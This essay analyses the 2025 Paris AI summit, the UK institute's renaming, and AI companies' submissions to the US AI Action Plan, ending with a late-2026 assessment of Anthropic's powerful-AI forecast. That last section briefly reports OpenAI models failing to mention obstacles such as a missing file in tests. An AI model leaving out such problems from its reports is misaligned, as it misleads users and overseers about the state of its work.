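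Counts of the signatories differ, but the best-supported figure is 58 countries, since a list of names exists for it. The French list has 73 entries, but it includes Estonia twice and 15 organisations, among them the AI company Hugging Face, which leaves 57 countries. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an organisation that promotes sustainability, counted 61 countries, perhaps because some joined late. The figure "over 100" is the number of countries that participants came from. China and India both signed.

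### Hashim's case against the summit

As the summit ended, Hashim argued in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that AGI might be about two years away. He argued that only meaningful international agreements could make countries put safety ahead of their own advantage, and that Paris had produced none.

Hashim took the date from the people building the technology, and made it conditional on believing them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could arrive within five years. Amodei expected human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030", so two years was the short end of the range. Hashim had his own doubts about it. On 14 February Transformer reported that Anthropic's base forecast for its 2027 revenue was $12 billion, which he said did not seem "particularly consistent" with AGI by that year. But his argument also holds for a longer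 estimate, because five years is still a short time to negotiate a treaty and set up a way of checking that countries comply.

The claim about agreements rests on a collective-action problem. Every country would be safer if all slowed down to test their systems, but any country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Companies are in the same position. Google DeepMind wrote in its new safety framework that it might follow its own procedures only if other developers adopted similar ones, which Transformer read as "a cry for regulation".

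Hashim went too far, though, when he wrote that the age of "non-binding commitments must end". The Seoul commitments were non-binding, and he used them as the standard that Paris had failed to meet. Transformer noted that they also led several companies to publish safety frameworks just before the summit, though Mistral, the French company the hosts promoted most heavily, was among those that had not published one. Voluntary promises can get a company to publish a framework, but they don't let anyone force the company to follow it when a rival is ahead.

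In 2026, Bengio told Transformer that it was in countries' "rational interest" to reach an international agreement, as they had over nuclear weapons. He did not expect a treaty from the next summit, but thought such meetings still helped because "international coordination can be informal".

The Paris summit produced no binding agreement, but neither had the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and Reuters had reported beforehand that the organisers wanted only a non-binding statement of principles. The fair complaint is that the Paris summit dropped the subject of catastrophic risk, which Hashim proved with the leaked text. His claim that governments "spent the week doing … nothing" was unfair to the organisers, who had spent it on other subjects.

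### What the others wanted

The French organisers thought the earlier summits had been too narrow. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they called for AI systems that "serve everyone" and for inclusive governance. The United Nations published a speech to the summit that made the case more strongly: a few companies and countries held most of the power over AI, most developing countries were "out in the cold", and the world risked dividing into AI "haves" and "have-nots". A country with no advanced AI companies has more reason to attend a meeting about access to computing power than one about how such companies should test their models, so the French agenda probably helped to attract signatures from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

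Bengio's report gave this agenda more support than Hashim's essay suggests. Its chapter on systemic risks covered jobs, energy use, market concentration and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The organisers could have presented the report as a basis for much of their programme. Instead Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". The report had set out the evidence and explained why experts disagreed about it. France's own AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, had written in a signed foreword to the report that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety".

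The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had reviewed Bengio's report before publication, was among the critics who wanted action on present harms as well as future ones. Moës asked for protection against "systemic risks and group-based harms". Transformer similarly noted that the draft offered little more than observatories, even on energy and work. This is a better criticism of the French agenda than the charge that it left out extinction, because it is based on the organisers' own priorities.

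Vice-President Vance rejected both agendas. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he told the summit, according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that safety rules requested by large established companies may serve those companies better than the public. This is a serious argument, because a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts the smallest most. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technology unless someone shows that it is harmful.

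Hashim dismissed Vance's speech as "jingoistic accelerationism" and did not answer its argument about established companies. He could have replied that governments can limit safety rules to the few developers rich enough to train the most powerful models. Vance's argument hardly explains why the United States refused to sign a statement that contained no regulation. Bradley's explanation, that the new administration would dislike the language of inclusion, fits better.

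The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Its spokesman denied any American influence and told reporters, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), "This is about our own national interest". The British were right about the text, and their complaint was close to that of the experts Transformer had quoted. But the government also had other motives. In January Transformer had relayed a report that British officials were afraid to regulate AI in case it upset Trump. Hashim did not mention this in his essay, where he took the British explanation at face value and called it "damning" for the statement, but three days after the summit he was much less trusting.

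### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February Kyle renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

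Many people saw the change as a retreat. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, which in 2023 had ranged from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared instead that "under the banner of security" the British institute would test systems superficially and approve them for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships. The British press release also announced such a partnership, an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to look for uses of AI in public services.

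Hashim disagreed with those who saw a retreat from catastrophic risk, writing "I think it's the opposite". He thought the new name was mostly an attempt "to suck up to Trump" but also sensible, in line with his view that safety would do better if kept separate from AI ethics. He predicted that others would follow and that people would soon hear much less about "AI safety" and much more about "AI security".

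The press release only partly supported his reading, because every danger it listed involved people misusing AI rather than AI acting against people's wishes. His better evidence was a statement by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) strengthened the case in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical in dealing with them.

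The institute's later work also supports Hashim. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. An agency retreating from the risk of losing control of AI would have had little reason to do this. Those who regretted the loss of work on bias were also right, because the government had announced it. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere.

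Hashim's prediction about language was less accurate. The AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat of a publication still called the International AI Safety Report. The American institute, now CAISI, has "standards" and "innovation" in its name, not "security".

He was more successful in predicting that safety and ethics would separate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but kept a section on jobs. Hashim had proposed almost exactly this division, with AI's effect on the workforce as the one exception. The report gave a scientific rather than political explanation, saying that evidence was thinnest on the emerging risks and that the UN's new panel could cover the broader ones.

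The international evidence so far is against what Hashim had hoped, that the separation would make safety easier for Republicans to accept. The United States had a member on the advisory panel for the first report, but Bengio and colleagues do not name it among the countries for the second. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned there against focusing on "safety and speculative risks". He was objecting to the focus on catastrophic risks, the part of the package that Hashim had expected Republicans to accept once bias was removed.

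## What AI companies and the public asked of the AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, the White House asked for suggestions for the AI Action Plan that Trump's January order had called for. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Anyone could reply, in up to 15 pages, until the end of 15 March. A White House press release from February, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), addressed the invitation to "the American people".

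The notice listed some twenty topics, including chips, energy, intellectual property, risks and safety standards. In it, the administration said that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate" and that the Plan was to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from doing so again. OSTP promised only to consider the comments.

Transformer covered the first replies briefly on 7 March. A week later, the day before the deadline, Hashim made the submissions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI his top story.

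### Three companies' requests

Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March that the government must be able to test any powerful AI system, American or foreign, for threats to national security. It asked the administration to keep US AISI and to give federal testers secure computers and expert staff. It said companies should have to run such tests themselves "if there is evidence" of critical risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. Anthropic also reported "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, so evidence of critical risks can't have seemed a remote prospect. Hashim's judgment that there was "nothing particularly stringent" in Anthropic's proposals is fair.

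Anthropic's requests on chips were firmer. It wanted the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a Tier 2 country could order almost 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. Someone barred from buying chips could still steal the weights of a model trained on them, and Anthropic also asked for help with security at AI companies, including classified channels to the intelligence agencies and new NIST standards for computing clusters.

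A reader commenting on a copy of Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong complained that the company had ignored the possibility of AI doing harm without anyone intending it. The complaint is nearly right, since the closest Anthropic came to the subject was to ask for a study of how to keep "sufficient control" over models that act with great independence. Hashim did not mention the gap.

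Google (2025) began its recommendations, submitted on 13 March, by complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models (preemption). It proposed that industry and government develop security standards together, and that federal agencies offer voluntary tests for major risks. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model.

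Google's most original idea was "home government" testing. A company would show that it had worked with its own government on narrow tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own tests, which would spare companies a lot of repeated work. But other governments would have to trust American testing, which Google wanted to keep voluntary and which in March 2025 depended on an institute with an uncertain future. Hashim also pointed out that Google did not explain what the national framework replacing state laws should require, which he thought would matter a lot.

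In the submission Lehane sent on 13 March, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate with a single federal office "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and that the office could test their models. In return, companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, along with classified information about threats and an easier route to government contracts. Lehane did not say what would happen if a test found a dangerous ability.

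He justified preemption by citing 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year. That figure overstates the problem he wanted to address, because it includes proposals of every kind, while the relief he requested covered only frontier model security. His example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Lehane also asked the government to defend fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If Chinese companies could train on everything and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". His argument leaves out the option of paying for licences. OpenAI signed a licensing deal with The Washington Post the following month, Transformer reported. Licensing everything a model trains on would be expensive and slow to negotiate, but that is a weaker claim than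 saying the race would be over.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Federal capacity to test; compulsory tests by companies if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary federal tests, with results that other countries accept | Voluntary cooperation in return for liability protection |
| State AI laws | No request | Preempt laws on frontier models | Preempt rules on frontier model security |
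| Export controls | Tighten, including a ban on H20 sales to China | Ease the burden on American cloud companies; improve enforcement | Keep the three tiers, with more countries in the top one |
| Copyright | No request | Protect fair use and text-and-data mining | Protect fair use as a matter of national security |

### Did OpenAI hide what it expected?

Hashim thought Google's submission was weaker than Anthropic's, and OpenAI's was weaker still. In Transformer, he called the tone of OpenAI's submission "utterly shameless" and complained that Lehane's five-page introduction did not mention AI risks. He argued that nobody who read it would learn that OpenAI's leaders expected "extremely disruptive, dangerous, and transformative technology" within a couple of years. Altman had once warned that AI could mean "lights out for everybody", but Lehane told Axios that the biggest risk might be "missing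 out on the opportunity".

The text supports part of this. The introduction refers repeatedly to the approach of AGI and compares it to the steam engine and the printing press, so Lehane did not hide that OpenAI expected a transformation. The only risks he mentioned in the introduction were those of using DeepSeek's models. He did not suggest there that American AI, including OpenAI's own, might be dangerous. That possibility appears only later, in a passing reference to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

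An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon pointed to that reference in reply. He also argued that his colleagues were "crafting their communication to the audience", because OpenAI had to find out what this White House would listen to. That explanation is believable, but OpenAI could have emphasized the danger in terms the administration favored, as Anthropic had a week earlier. Anthropic's submission to the same office put the danger near the front and used the administration's own language of American dominance and competition with China.

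### IBM and open weights

IBM (2025), which publishes open-weight models, had replied on 28 February. Like Google and OpenAI, it wanted preemption, and it asked Congress not to require outside audits of AI systems. It mainly asked the government to support open models and to restrict exports of hardware but not of weights. IBM argued that open weights let outside researchers find and fix faults, and let small companies build products without paying to train a model from scratch. It wrote that the benefits were "overwhelmingly evident" and that there was "a lack of evidence" of risk.

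IBM relied on two reports from 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government not to restrict open weights. Researchers at RAND had found that leading models gave people planning a biological attack only what they could get from an internet search.

On 7 March Transformer called IBM's claim about evidence "demonstrably false". Hashim wrote that open-weight models were already responsible for hacking, Chinese surveillance operations and sexual deepfakes of children. He was right that evidence of harm existed, and IBM's evidence on biological risk was quickly becoming outdated, because the RAND work was a year old and Anthropic was now reporting progress in that area. But his examples don't answer IBM's policy argument. To justify restricting weights, a government would have to show that the restriction would prevent enough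 harm to outweigh the lost benefits, and his examples cover only the harms.

### The regulatory moat

Hashim hoped the submissions would end the "always absurd" idea that companies had promoted AI risk "to get a regulatory moat". According to this theory, large AI companies talk up the dangers of their technology to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Vance had hinted at it in Paris. The same issue of Transformer included another example from the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies, which claimed that a New York safety bill would "effectively crown the existing tech giants".

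The submissions are evidence against the theory that large AI companies seek regulation to limit competition. Google and OpenAI asked for less regulation, and OpenAI wanted start-ups to have the same liability protection as large companies. OpenAI's position on copyright also fits the theory badly. It could afford licences that would ruin a small competitor, so it might have welcomed having to buy them if it wanted to limit competition.

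But the theory concerns why companies warned about AI in earlier years. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI's requests to a president who had just revoked the main AI order are weak evidence of its motives under his predecessor. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors in 2023 could have decided by 2025 that it would gain more from deregulation.

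Hashim's own criticism further weakens the inference. He had just argued that the submission misrepresented what OpenAI's leaders believed, and Roon had more or less agreed that the company wrote it to please the White House, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI really wanted.

Companies can seek protection from competitors in other ways. OpenAI suggested that allied countries ban Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks", at a time when DeepSeek was undercutting its prices. Google later proposed, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, that an industry-funded body regulate frontier AI under federal oversight. The United States already supervises stockbrokers and electricity grids this way, so the proposal is not sinister in itself, but established companies would probably have a lot of influence over a regulator they paid for. The submissions show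 that not all the big AI companies were still seeking strict regulation in 2025. They do not establish whether those that had asked for it before did so out of sincere worry, commercial interest or both.

### What 10,068 comments said

In late April the government published the 10,068 replies, and Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* analysed them. Hashim had an AI model summarise each one and put the summaries on a searchable dashboard. He also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarise the summaries.

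Most of the attention in March went to companies, but Hashim was later struck by how many members of the public had written and how hostile they were to AI. Copyright was "by far the most common topic". Thousands of people described the way companies train their models as "theft" and wanted the government to stop it, while OpenAI and Google had asked the government to protect the practice. Others worried about jobs, the environment and safety, including the risk of human extinction. A surprising number thought AI was overhyped. Members of the public mostly wanted regulation, unlike most of the industry.

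The analysis was useful, and nobody could have read all the comments in time for a weekly newsletter. But Hashim gave no count for each topic and no estimate of how often the model had misread a comment. A summary of summaries can also repeat earlier mistakes, and it tends to lose unusual arguments. Hashim said that AI had assisted the analysis, and he let readers download the original comments so they could check the results.

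Even a perfect count of the comments would not have measured American opinion, because people chose whether to write, and those who feel that a company has taken their work have a stronger reason to write than those who quite like ChatGPT. The government also removed duplicates, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page for the replies. If many people sent the same letter, the total understates how many took part. The comments are good evidence that many people were angry about copyright, and of what they argued. Measuring what share of the public agreed with them would take a poll with a random sample.

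### What the Plan gave them

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, gave IBM much of what it had asked for. The Plan endorsed open-weight models for their value to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and let developers decide whether to release their models' weights.

The other three companies had all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models, and the Plan gave this work to CAISI, the renamed US AISI, in partnership with developers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the Plan's section on this testing among the most promising. Anthropic also welcomed it, along with the Plan's support for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. But Anthropic wanted a legal duty to publish safety tests, and wrote that it "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency.

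The Plan promised stricter enforcement of export controls and fewer loopholes, as Anthropic wanted. But shortly before, the administration had reversed its policy and allowed sales to China of the H20, the chip Anthropic cared about most. Anthropic said the sales would "squander an opportunity" to extend the American lead.

The public complained most about copyright, but none of the Plan's 30 headings mentions it. The White House responded to fears about jobs by promising that AI would complement people's work and ordering studies of its effect on employment. The promise to reject "radical climate dogma" is unlikely to have reassured commenters worried about the environment.

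Trump's January order and the request for comments had both pointed towards deregulation before any company replied. The overlap between the companies' requests and the Plan shows that the industry and the administration agreed on a lot, but it can't show who persuaded whom or that the companies wrote the Plan.

### Preemption in late 2026

The companies that wanted preemption did not get it from the Plan. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". The Plan could hardly have done more, because only Congress can preempt state law in the way OpenAI wanted, as Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote.

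Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* records the defeat of a ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025, three weeks before the Plan. In December the industry's supporters tried to attach preemption to a defence bill, but Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that they appeared to have failed. Trump then issued an executive order calling for a national framework. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its outline, which was very similar to what OpenAI had asked for a year earlier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), it would protect developers from lawsuits and avoid compulsory licences for training data.

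In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a compromise, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Unlike the trade OpenAI had proposed, the draft would give companies preemption in exchange for compulsory inspection. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

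In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but saw no quick way to pass a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still contesting every federal move to preempt state AI laws at the end of November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard has become possible.

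### Anthropic's forecast

On 7 March 2025 Hashim noted in Transformer that Anthropic had made its most specific prediction yet: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". He attributed the sentence to the company's submission, but it comes from Anthropic's blog post about the submission. The submission is more cautious, stating that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Now that the date has arrived, a delay of several years would prove the blog post's prediction wrong but would still be consistent with the submission.

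Anthropic defined powerful AI by four abilities:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use of every interface available to a person doing digital work, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- reasoning independently through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would
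- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

By December 2026, AI had reached the Nobel standard in mathematics. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

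But Anthropic wrote "most disciplines", and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than any of 24 human experts. A month later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts, which are weaknesses in the part of research that wins prizes.

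The other digital abilities have largely arrived. OpenAI's personal agents browse the web, send email and buy things through their users' accounts, as Fortune's December article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* described. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Models less reliably behave like a good employee when something goes wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it reported that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model had.

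Control of physical equipment is the hardest of the four to judge, because Anthropic did not say how well a system had to operate a laboratory or factory. Overall, the forecast was close. AI in December 2026 exceeds the definition in mathematics but falls short of it in ordinary research, and the deadline for the firmer version of the prediction is early 2027.
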